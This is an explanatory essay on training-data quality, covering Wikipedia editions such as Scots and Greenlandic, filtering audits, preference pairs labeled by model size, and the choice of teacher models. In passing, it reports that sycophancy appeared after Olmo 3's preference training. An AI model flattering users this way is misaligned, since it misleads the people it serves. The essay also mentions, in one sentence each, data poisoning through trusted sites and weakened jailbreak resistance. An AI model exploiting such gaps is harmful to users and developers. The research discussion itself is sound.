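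People can't label trillions of tokens, so a developer would need another classifier to decide which ones are unwanted. If that classifier learns from page labels, with every token in a bad page marked as bad, it has the same problem as a page classifier that learns from site labels. It could learn to treat good words as bad because they appear in bad pages. A developer can check for this by having people label the tokens of a few hundred pages, especially pages that mix good and bad text, and comparing their labels with the classifier's.

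## Wikipedia: one reputation for many editions and pages

Many quality classifiers use Wikipedia as their model of good text, but Wikipedia's articles usually enter training data without a quality filter. According to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022), almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article, regardless of quality or subject. Wikipedia owes its reputation largely to the English edition, but it has about 65 million articles in more than 340 languages, and the volunteers on each edition write independently of the others. A developer who trusts all of Wikipedia because the English edition is good infers the quality of the other editions from the English one, and the quality of each page from its edition.

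### The case for trusting all of it

Anyone can change an article in the English edition, but other editors can undo the change or dispute it on the article's discussion page. This review is weaker where there are fewer editors. In *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, Baker and Al Sawadi (2026) compared 80 English articles with 20 Arabic ones and found less editing, fewer reversals and less debate in the Arabic sample. The sample is small, and few reversals could mean that there are few errors or that few people are looking for them.

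The speed of review matters because a developer copies Wikipedia on a particular day, including any errors it contains that day. Suppose an error-free page lasts 1,000 days on average before someone adds a serious error. If editors fix each error within a day, about 0.1 percent of pages will contain one when the developer copies them. If editors of a small edition take 200 days, about 17 percent of its pages will contain one.

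Benchmark results also support including Wikipedia. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) cite a comparison in which models trained on 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia did only slightly worse on three language benchmarks than models trained on 745 gigabytes of C4. But they point out that many of these benchmark tasks come from Wikipedia, which gives models trained on it an advantage. Benchmarks built from Wikipedia also often use its best or most prominent articles, so a good score is weak evidence of the value of the other pages. In the DataComp-LM tests described earlier, adding Wikipedia and other well-regarded collections helped only when the web text was poorly filtered.

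The smaller editions also contain material that the English one lacks. In *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, Taylor (2026) found that the other 35 editions cite 2.3 million research publications that the English edition doesn't. A citation doesn't make an article accurate, but a developer who used only the English edition would miss a lot of sourced material.

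### Scots and Greenlandic

In August 2020, news outlets reported that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written at least 20,000 articles in the Scots edition, roughly a third of the total. Most were in English with altered spellings. Robert McColl Millar, a professor of Scottish language at the University of Aberdeen, said the articles showed very limited knowledge of Scots. People had complained about the edition's prose since at least 2008, but outsiders had a reason to trust it because it was part of Wikipedia.

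A Scots speaker could have found the problem quickly. If a third of the pages are bad, someone who reads ten at random has about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one bad page. But a developer who doesn't know Scots might read all ten and notice nothing wrong.

Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two contributed to its Wikipedia over two decades. In September 2025, a member of the committee that rules on closing editions accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. The comment reproduced in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* describes most of the articles as short or unintelligible. Some came from experimental translation programs, and later ones came from AI tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete these pages.

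Machine-translated pages can make later translation models worse. Suppose a model has seen little Greenlandic and invents a word. If someone publishes its translation on Wikipedia, another developer may collect the page as real Greenlandic, and the next model will be more likely to use the invented word. Quartz's *The Scots Wikipedia page scandal highlights AI's data problem* (2020) describes this cycle for Cebuano, a Philippine language whose Wikipedia edition is mostly the work of one bot. It quotes the researcher David Yarowsky: "You're basically learning from a bad version of what you already have." Quartz also notes that Cebuano speakers have more to lose than Scots speakers, who can use AI tools in English just as easily.

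### A hundred lines per language

In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to inspect text from five public multilingual datasets, four drawn from the wider web and one, WikiMatrix, from Wikipedia. The volunteers examined samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 collections, each made up of one dataset's text in one language or language pair. In 87 collections, less than half the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was.

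WikiMatrix, which consists of sentences from different Wikipedia editions that a program has matched as translations of each other, did especially badly. The volunteers checked 20 languages paired with English, and in 19 of them, fewer than half the sentence pairs were correct. On average, 24 percent were correct and 68 percent were in the right languages but had different meanings. In one pair, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, while the Dutch one names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

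Both of those sentences were true when Johnson and Rutte held office. The audit therefore mostly measures how well the program matched sentences, and is weak evidence about the articles. But it shows why the reputation of Wikipedia's articles doesn't establish the quality of a dataset made from them. Each example is a pair of sentences that no Wikipedia editor reviewed as a pair.

These problems were easy to miss because large languages dominate the overall averages. In mC4, a web dataset, the share of correct lines was 72 percent when each language counted equally and 93 percent when languages were weighted by size. English alone accounts for 36 percent of mC4's sentences. Someone who sampled lines from the whole dataset would mostly see good text in a few large languages and could miss a small language that had almost no good text. Kreutzer and colleagues chose to include many of the smallest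 collections, so their equal-weight averages may be worse than the averages for all the languages in each dataset.

The check is quick, taking a volunteer from less than two minutes to about two hours for 100 lines. On a subset of one dataset, volunteers who didn't know the language agreed with proficient speakers 79 percent of the time about whether a line was correct. But Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no category for unnatural text in the right language. A similar audit could have missed many of the false Scots articles, particularly if the reader didn't know Scots.

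An error in how Wikipedia labels an edition can also spread to other data. The edition in Alemannic, a group of German dialects, uses the code "als", which the international standard assigns to a form of Albanian. Language-identification programs trained on Wikipedia can copy the mistake. OSCAR, one of the web datasets in the audit, was built with such a program and contains Alemannic text under the Albanian code.

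### Automatic filters for every edition but English

Having speakers read every edition would be too expensive, so Tatariya and colleagues ran three automatic filters on all the non-English ones. Developers normally use such filters to clean raw web text.

| Filter | What it removes | Share of articles | Share of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Characters from scripts the language doesn't officially use | 0.01% | 3.33% |
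| Exact duplicates | Articles with the same text as another | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near duplicates | Articles that overlap with another by more than 85% | 28.33% | 8.18% |

Together the filters removed about 29 percent of the articles but only 12 percent of the text, because the duplicates were mostly short. The exact-duplicate filter alone removed almost 60 percent of the Yoruba edition's 33,819 articles, and many of those removed contained only the word for "Reference". In the Dagbani edition, from Ghana, 48 articles about different places had the same text. The script filter caught an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly a copy of the English one.

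An edition's size was a poor guide to how much of it survived filtering. The near-duplicate filter removed 80 percent of the 6.1 million Cebuano articles and 47 percent of the 2.6 million Swedish ones. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much the filters left, and 113 editions in languages with very few resources reached the top tier. A developer who dropped every small edition would lose many that look sound by this measure.

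The filters seem to catch many pages written by bots. Across editions, the share of articles that the near-duplicate filter removed had a correlation of 0.63 with the estimated share written by bots. This correlation is ecological, so it doesn't establish that bots wrote the removed pages. In the Cebuano edition, however, if bots wrote 99 percent of the articles and the filter removed 80 percent, then bots must have written at least 98 percent of the removed ones. In the Swedish edition, where bots wrote 68 percent of the articles, they could have written anywhere from 32 to 100 percent of the removed ones.

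Passing the filters is also weak evidence that a page is good. Twenty thousand different articles in false Scots would probably pass, because the text is in the right alphabet and doesn't repeat. A page that fails may be harmless. The near-duplicate filter caught articles in Pangasinan, another Philippine language, that give the population and area of different regions in almost identical sentences. Each article could be correct and useful to a reader. The problem is how often the template repeats across the edition, which isn't visible in a single article.

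### Effects on trained models

Tatariya and colleagues then trained small models, of about 10 million parameters each, on the original and filtered editions, starting with 50 languages. They tested how well each model identified the topic of a text. In most languages, the two models' scores were within 0.05 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the model trained on the filtered edition had less data. Filtering raised the Cebuano score by 12 percent. But it lowered the score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, by 0.12, probably because its edition had only 13,000 articles and the filters removed more than half.

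To check whether removing articles at random would have worked as well, they also trained models on random selections with the same number of articles as the filters had kept. These models did worse on average than those trained on the filtered articles, especially in the lower tiers, so the filters were removing pages that contributed less than the typical page.

Filtering helped more when they started with XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, and adapted it to languages it hadn't been trained on. Scores for the best editions hardly changed, while most of the others improved. Acehnese gained 0.08 this time, perhaps because a model already trained on other languages needs less text to learn a new one. On a reading-comprehension test, all but one of the adapted models did better with filtered data.

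In a last experiment, they trained two larger models from scratch on 100 editions, one on the original text and one on the filtered text. The differences were again mostly small. When the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the one trained on filtered text scored slightly lower in all but two languages.

Removing pages this way seems to do little harm in most editions and some good in the worst ones. But a model may need only a few familiar words to identify a topic, so the topic test probably wouldn't reveal whether it had learned bad grammar. All the models were also small by current standards and of a type that doesn't generate text. Tatariya and colleagues tried similar experiments with models that do, but those had apparently already been trained on Wikipedia.

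Kreutzer and colleagues also compared their quality ratings for 21 languages with the scores of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix and similar data. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of correct sentences. This suggests that a large, mixed collection can be more useful than a small, clean one. But correlations across languages don't show what would happen if a developer removed the incorrect sentences from one language's data.

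Removing them can also remove correct sentences. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a stronger language-identification program on the worst collections in CCAligned, another of the five datasets. The typical share of correct sentences rose from 14 to 44 percent, but the program discarded more than three quarters of the correct sentences. For a language with little text, that could leave too little to train on.

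### Reputations that go out of date

An edition can change after it is rated. After the reports of 2020, Scots speakers and other volunteers reviewed the Scots edition and deleted most of the teenager's articles. It had about 55,000 articles in 2018 and has about 34,000 now. A developer who still excludes it because of the scandal may be discarding pages that speakers have since checked. The false Scots is still in copies from 2019, so a developer who trains on one of those is still using it.

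Pages can also get worse. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations had introduced errors. A developer who copied the articles before editors corrected them would have kept the errors, so a dataset should record the date of its copy as well as the site. When a developer updates the dataset, pages that are new or changed since the last copy most need checking.

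Some changes are deliberate. Researchers have shown that people can plant content in training sets through trusted sites, and a developer who accepts every page from such a site has no check to stop it.

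## Preference pairs labelled by which model wrote them

A wrong label on a preference pair trains the model to avoid the better of two responses, whereas one poor web page among billions hardly affects a model. Developers who always mark the stronger model's response as chosen accept some wrong labels so that they don't have to judge each pair.

### Ranking five versions of one model

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, trained a reward model on such labels to avoid relying on human ratings or a commercial model. For their system, ALMoST, they assumed that a response is better if it comes from a larger model, or from a model whose prompt contains more or better example conversations. They had five versions of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, answer 10,000 prompts, and always ranked the five versions' responses in the same order. To check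 the assumptions, they had GPT-4 compare several versions' answers to 80 questions with those of another model, Alpaca, presenting each pair in both orders.

| Assumed rank | Parameters | Examples in the prompt | Wins against Alpaca, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion | 3 detailed | 77 |
| 2 | 30 billion | 5 ordinary | 39 |
| 3 | 13 billion | 3 ordinary | 17 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3 ordinary | 12 |
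| 5 | 7 billion | 1 ordinary | 12 |

The order was roughly right on average, but the bottom two versions did equally well, so labels ranking one above the other had almost no basis. Size was also a poor guide when the prompts differed in quality. A 7-billion-parameter version with the detailed examples, which wasn't among the five, won 52 comparisons, while the 30-billion-parameter version with ordinary examples won 39.

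Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are "often wrong" for individual responses, because a model's output is partly random. They therefore discarded responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and many pairs whose chosen response was unusually short. They also trained a second reward model on ratings from a question-and-answer website and kept only the pairs in which it scored the chosen response higher. Five responses to each of 10,000 prompts make 100,000 possible pairs, of which about 13,700 were used for training.

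The resulting reward model matched people's preferences 65.2 percent of the time, as often as one trained on 11,738 human-labeled pairs. When Kim and colleagues left out the filter for stock phrases and short responses, accuracy fell to 55.5 percent, below the 59.4 percent achieved by always picking the longer response. The labels were therefore of little use without a filter that checked the responses themselves, even by crude rules.

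### Re-judging the Orca pairs

Intel published the Orca pairs, a popular set of 12,859 preference pairs in which the chosen response always came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Argilla, which makes data-labeling tools, had an AI judge score both responses in every pair, as described in its *Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo*. The script shuffled the responses first so that the judge couldn't favor the chosen one because of its position.

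The judge gave both responses the same score in about 4,000 pairs and preferred the rejected response in about 2,000. It confirmed the original label in the other 6,900 or so, which is 53 percent of all pairs and about 77 percent of the pairs that weren't ties. If ties contribute nothing to training and each reversed label cancels out a correct one, about 38 percent of the original signal remains (53 percent confirmed minus 16 percent reversed, subtracted before rounding).

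The true share of correct labels could be lower, because the judge was a version of GPT-4 and may have favored responses that resembled its own. Some ties may also be small differences that the scoring scale was too coarse to show.

Argilla then dropped the ties, the pairs whose better response scored below 8, and the pairs whose prompts closely matched a mathematics benchmark. This left 5,922 pairs, and a model trained on them did better than the same model trained on the full set. dvilasuero (2024), who announced the dataset, presented this as evidence that quality matters more than quantity. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of correcting 2,000 labels from that of removing weak or uninformative pairs.

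A single label can leave out the chosen response's shortcomings. A reader of the announcement commented on a pair in which the chosen response followed an instruction to write one sentence, while the rejected response contained more of the relevant information. The reader agreed with the label but thought the chosen response could have been better.

### The case for labeling by size

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents the best evidence that labels based on model size can work. It argues that preference training depends mainly on the difference between the two responses, so the chosen response doesn't have to be good in absolute terms.

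An early experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which both responses came from weaker models. Imitating the chosen responses through SFT lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, but training on the same pairs with DPO raised it slightly, to 64.5. SFT trains a model to reproduce the whole chosen response, including its mistakes, while DPO trains it toward whatever distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

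Their main experiment replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, a model whose developers published their full training recipe. Those developers collected responses from many strong models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took responses from only two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They marked the 3B model's response as chosen in all of the roughly 265,000 pairs. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model that Tülu 3's developers had started from.

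| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, labeled by size | 63.4 |
| Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original data, labeled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The 3B model averaged 57.5, so the trained model scored well above both models that wrote its data. GPT-4o agreed with the size label on 80.5 percent of the pairs, and training on either set of labels gave nearly the same average. The approach also worked on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which averaged 55.0 with size labels and 54.8 with its developers' preference data.

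The two models had similar averages but differed on individual tests. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.4 on a test of truthfulness, and the one trained on size labels scored 57.7. But the model trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse on a chat benchmark that penalizes length, probably because GPT-4o prefers longer responses and the model had learned to write them. GPT-4o's labels can also be wrong. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human raters only about 65 percent of the time.

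Size labels did fail for one kind of safety, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The 3B model was better on average, but it scored 57.6 on jailbreak resistance, while the 1.5B model scored 71.1. Training on the 3B model's responses as the preferred ones lowered the student's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Tülu 3's original data lowered it less, to 79.1. A developer who cares about jailbreaks would need to check that the larger model resists them better before labeling by size.

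### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues then tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. To measure the gap in quality, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Students improved more as the average gap grew, up to about 0.55 points, and then the gains levelled off.

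The quality of the chosen model also stopped mattering much once that model was about as good as the student. DPO with the 3B model's responses as chosen worked better than SFT on the 72B model's responses. But the student had already gone through SFT on strong responses, which may have left less to gain from more of them. A chosen model much weaker than the student was less useful, and choosing the 1.5B model's responses over the 0.5B model's raised the average by only 2.1 points.

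Two of the 21 pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. The larger model was still better on average in both, but the gap was small. Wrong labels can't fully explain the harm unless they outnumbered the right ones, because otherwise the labels would still favor the better responses overall. Geng and colleagues found that DPO had made both responses in these pairs less likely. They suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the student can write, because the student then learns to avoid good behavior. If so, a developer has to consider how good the rejected responses are compared with the student's own, as well as whether the chosen model is stronger.

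### Why 80 percent can be enough

The label-error formula helps explain the similar averages. If GPT-4o's verdicts are correct and the errors are random, 19.5 percent of the size labels are wrong, which reduces the signal to 1 − 2 × 0.195 = 0.61 of its full strength. A model would need about 1 / 0.61² = 2.7 times as many pairs to learn equally well. The 265,000 pairs would then teach a model about as much as almost 100,000 perfectly labeled ones, which may be plenty if preference training stops improving a model with far fewer. The errors also probably fall mostly on pairs of about equally good responses, where a wrong label does little harm.

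Geng and colleagues proved a result of this kind for logistic regression, a much simpler model. In their proof, each model answers yes-or-no questions by weighting many features, and its weights define a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and that of a perfect model. At 0 degrees it is always right, at 36 degrees it is right 80 percent of the time, and at 90 degrees it does no better than guessing.

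Two teachers answer every question, and training always pushes the student toward the better teacher's answer and away from the worse one's. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. Averaged over all questions, the student therefore moves in the direction

update = better teacher's direction − worse teacher's direction

Here each direction has length 1. Let c, r and s be the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the perfect model. A larger cosine means higher accuracy. The part of the update that points toward the perfect model is c − r, which is positive even if both teachers are weak. The rest of the update comes from the teachers' mistakes. The student improves at first if

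(c − r) × (1 − s²) − s × overlap > 0

The overlap is positive when the mistakes in the update point the same way as the student's mistakes and make those mistakes worse. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. For a student that is right 80 percent of the time and teachers that are right 70 and 60 percent of the time, the first term is about 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.10. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, even though both teachers are worse than the student.

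The gain guaranteed by the theorem can be very small. If the three models' mistakes are unrelated, the proof's equations put the student's peak accuracy in this example at about 80.2 percent, a gain of only 0.2 points. Moving the student about twice as far in the same direction returns it to 80 percent, and continuing indefinitely would lower it to about 57 percent, below both teachers. Geng and colleagues do say that training has to stop at the right time. The language models in their experiments gained far more than 0.2 points, so the proof shows that a student can improve beyond its teachers but doesn't explain the size of the gains they found.

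### One pair of models, one set of habits

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in reply, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, that systematic errors are a greater danger than random ones. If the same two models write every pair, any difference in style between them predicts the label, as bullet points did in the earlier example.

Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 70 percent of its responses and the rejected model in 20 percent. A rule that looks only at bullet points would guess that the response with bullets is the chosen one, and would toss a coin if both or neither have them. If the two models use bullets independently of each other, the outcomes are:

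| Which response has bullets | Share of pairs | Pairs guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | 56% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 0% |
| Both or neither | 38% | 19% |

The rule is right in 75 percent of pairs without considering what either response says. The general formula is

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p − q|

where p and q are the shares of the chosen and rejected models' responses that have the feature. To derive it, let a be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has bullets, and b the share in which only the rejected one does. The rule gets all of a right and half of the ties, so its accuracy is a + (1 − a − b) / 2, which equals 1/2 + (a − b) / 2. Pairs in which both responses have bullets add equally to p and q, so a − b is the same as p − q. If the rejected model uses bullets more often, the rule simply picks the response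 without them, which is why the formula uses the absolute difference.

Curci and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the two models write independently, but by the argument above, it also holds when they don't, for example if both models use bullets mostly for the same prompts. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap between p and q stays the same.

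An overall average can also hide the problem. Suppose the chosen model uses bullets in 70 percent of mathematics answers and 20 percent of letters, and the rejected model does the reverse. With equal numbers of each, both models use bullets 45 percent of the time, and the simple rule is right only half the time. But a student can easily tell mathematics from letters, so it could prefer bullets in mathematics and avoid them in letters, and be right 75 percent of the time in both.

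An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how strongly a model can respond to a difference in style. They took a Llama model that normally wrote about six bold section headings per response and trained it on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Afterward it wrote 81 headings per response, turning nearly every word into one. They had used the number of headings to stand for quality, to show that a model can go beyond its training examples. But a model can also exaggerate an unwanted habit in the same way.

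### Results with single pairs

Curci and colleagues tested their argument with the preference data made for OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. Many models had written the original responses, and an AI judge had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of one pair of models, labeled by model size. They did this separately for five pairs. The table shows how much OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks changed from its starting score of 38.75, and how often the chosen response was the longer one.

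| Preference data | Change in average score | Chosen response longer |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | +4.80 | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | 82% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 | 48% |

The five single pairs lowered the average by 0.14 points, while the original data raised it by 4.80. Across six other models with up to 8 billion parameters, the original data raised every model's average, while responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B raised it for three models and lowered it for the other three.

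During training, students learned to tell chosen from rejected responses more reliably with single pairs, by about 27 percentage points, but this didn't improve their benchmark scores. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were learning style. They also trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, in responses to mathematics problems. It scored 83 percent at separating chosen from rejected responses for one pair of models and 100 percent for another, where chance is 50 percent.

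This shows that students had a shortcut available, but not that the shortcut caused the poor results. Length, the most obvious difference, doesn't fit the pattern for OLMo 2 1B, since the two pairs that improved it were among those with the largest length bias. The training method also adjusts for length. Curci and colleagues didn't retrain without the style differences, because such a varied dataset had too many possible differences to control. Their comparison with the original data also changes several things at once, including the number of models, the quality of the responses and the way the pairs were labeled.

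### How more generators help

Using more models weakens the shortcut if the model with a given habit writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. Suppose every pair has one response from a model that uses bullets 70 percent of the time and one from a model that uses them 20 percent of the time, but the first model's response is chosen in only 60 percent of pairs. The average gap in bullet use between chosen and rejected responses is then 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 points, and the bullet rule's accuracy falls from 75 to 55 percent. ALMoST's ranking has some of this protection because its three middle versions write both chosen and rejected responses.

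The protection is incomplete if better models generally use more bullets. Bullets would then still predict the label, however many models a developer added.

To test this without a judge, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on three benchmarks. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and marked the response from the higher tier as chosen. Responses from middle-tier models were sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so a middle-tier model's style didn't reveal the label.

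| Model trained | Single pairs, average | Nine models, labeled by tier | Original data, labeled by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine models helped three of the four students, but it closed at most about two fifths of the gap to the original data. Some of the improvement may come from the particular models added. In a closer comparison, the researchers mixed responses from the seven models they had already used in single pairs. The mix beat the single-pair average for three of the four students, but by less than 0.4 points. More variety seems to help, but most of the judged data's advantage remains unexplained.

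### Olmo 3 and the disagreement

Ettinger and colleagues used both kinds of label for Olmo 3. For Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, they made 200,000 pairs, always choosing Qwen3 32B's response over Qwen3 0.6B's. Few open models wrote out their reasoning this way, so there was no varied pool of responses for a judge to rank. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses had made their model worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average score from 70.1 to 72.7 in a single run.

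For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, the Olmo 3 team combined pairs labeled by model size with pairs labeled by a GPT judge and reported "mutually complementary gains". They also capped the difference in length between the two responses at 100 tokens, which limits how much the model can learn to prefer a response for its length. Benchmark averages don't capture every effect of this training, such as the sycophancy that appeared after Olmo 3's DPO stage.

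Training on preference pairs from two models raised OLMo 2 1B's average by only 0.67 points in an experiment by Curci and colleagues, who had turned off the two models' written reasoning. Pairs from the same two models improved Olmo 3 Think, so a fixed choice of two models can work well in some conditions.

The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain why Geng and colleagues' results differ so much from Curci and colleagues'. Both tested instruction following, truthfulness and two kinds of mathematics, though not with identical versions of every test. On those four, Geng and colleagues' size-labeled pairs improved OLMo 2 7B by an average of 6.1 points, and the judged data from the model's developers improved it by 7.0. The judged data's advantage was slightly larger than on the full set of benchmarks, but far smaller than the difference between +4.80 and −0.14.

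Style also doesn't seem to have done much harm in Geng and colleagues' main experiment. GPT-4o reversed up to 19.5 percent of the labels when it relabeled the Qwen 2.5 pairs. If the reversals were unrelated to bullets, they would cut the accuracy of the bullet rule in the earlier example from 75 to about 65 percent. A student relying on style should therefore have improved with GPT-4o's labels, but average performance fell slightly. GPT-4o's preference for longer responses may have offset some of the benefit. The two Qwen 2.5 models may also have been unusually similar in style. Their responses differed in average length by less than 10 percent, with the chosen ones shorter.

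The model being trained probably matters more. Geng and colleagues' large gains, and Olmo 3's, came from models with at least 7 billion parameters that had been through SFT but not preference training. When Geng and colleagues started from a finished Llama chat model and preferred its own responses to those of a smaller Llama, the average rose by only 0.4 points. Most of the models that Curci and colleagues trained were also finished chat models, and their gains from single pairs were also small. The exception was OLMo 2 1B, which had only been through SFT and improved a great deal with judged data. It may have been too small to learn from the subtler differences between two models' responses, but no experiment has tested this directly.

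Training settings may account for some of the rest. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model, and Curci and colleagues found that single pairs often made a model much worse at the highest rate they tried. So they also tried rates as low as a hundredth of that. With Qwen3 32B preferred over Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen2 1.5B's score changed by less than one point on every benchmark, as one would expect if training had barely changed the model. Curci and colleagues see the sensitivity to learning rate as further evidence of a harmful shortcut. It also fits Geng and colleagues' theorem, in which a useful signal helps only if training stops in time.

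Two experiments could settle much of the disagreement. Training OLMo 2 1B on the Qwen 2.5 pairs that worked for OLMo 2 7B would show whether the student or the choice of generators made the difference. A second experiment could have a judge relabel the single-pair data that failed, then retrain on it. If the scores stayed low, the size labels weren't the main problem, and a developer would do better to spend money on more varied responses than on a judge.

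## Strong models as teachers

Unlike preference training, SFT trains the student to imitate whatever the teacher wrote, so it seems natural to pick the teacher with the best benchmark scores. This choice assumes that good models write good responses and that good responses make good training data. The first assumption infers the quality of each response from the quality of its source. The second can fail even when someone has accurately judged the quality of every response, because a response's training value also depends on the student.

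### Filtering one model's responses

Alpaca, a 2023 chat model from Stanford, was trained on 52,002 instructions with responses written by one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, kept the 9,229 examples with scores of at least 4.5, and trained Meta's LLaMA on them with Alpaca's original settings.

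GPT-4 rated the new model's answers higher than Alpaca's on all four test sets. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and the new model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. A model trained on a random 9,000 examples did worse than the new model, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

The filter removed about 43,000 of the 52,002 responses, but ChatGPT had given roughly 30,000 of them a 4 out of 5. When Chen and colleagues dropped only the responses rated below 4, which left about 39,000, the resulting model beat Alpaca on just two of the four test sets.

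The strict filter also had drawbacks. On the knowledge test MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 when trained on the filtered data and 40.9 when trained on the full set. ChatGPT rated each response separately, so nothing kept the subjects in balance. The filter removed a slightly larger share of the coding examples than of the data as a whole, cutting them from 718 to 85, and the model showed no advantage in coding.

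Chen and colleagues then applied the same filter to GPT-4's responses to Alpaca's instructions. About a quarter passed, compared with 18 percent for text-davinci-003. By this measure, most responses from a much stronger model still failed. But ChatGPT, which did the scoring, was weaker than GPT-4, so its scores may not reflect some of what made GPT-4's responses better.

Later researchers had trouble getting similar gains from other filters. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested popular selection methods across several datasets and benchmarks and found that they often failed to beat a random sample. Selecting the data could also cost more than training on all of it. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks from a pool of 5.8 million. Students averaged 41.1 with a random sample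 balanced across sources, 35.8 with examples chosen for difficulty, and 50.5 with examples that resembled a few samples of the target task.

These results are only limited evidence against AI judges. Ivison and colleagues didn't test a judge like the one in AlpaGasus. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) also found little advantage over random selection, but it tested only methods that work without an outside model. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), filtering with the model DeepSeek-V3 consistently beat random filtering for a small Llama 2 model. The later studies agree that variety matters. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that students did better when the selected examples resembled the full dataset more closely, and that choosing only difficult examples often did no better than random selection.

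Filtering can help more when a program can check the result. *CLI-Universe* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of an AI agent working in a command-line terminal. The student scored 28.2 when trained on all 10,000 records and 33.4 when trained on the 6,000 in which the agent's work passed every test. Replacing the teacher with another strong model lowered the score from 33.4 to 31.2. In this experiment, checking each record mattered more than the choice between two strong teachers, although Guha and colleagues found no such benefit from verifying answers in mathematics.

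### The larger-models paradox

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 models as teachers. In the main experiment, each teacher answered the same 100,000 instructions, and the researchers trained five small base models on each set of answers. They then tested the students on two chat benchmarks in which a GPT model compares answers, and averaged the two win rates.

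They also trained a larger student, Llama 3.1 8B, on the answers of 11 teachers from three families:

| Teacher family | Teacher sizes (billions of parameters) | Student's average win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 13.7, 21.6, 21.1, 20.1, 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | 14.3, 17.9, 16.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 17.5, 24.0, 25.0 |

The smallest model in every family was the worst teacher, but the largest wasn't always the best. Across families, size was a poor guide to how well a model taught, since the student learned less from the 405-billion-parameter Llama than from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Xu and colleagues call this the larger models' paradox.

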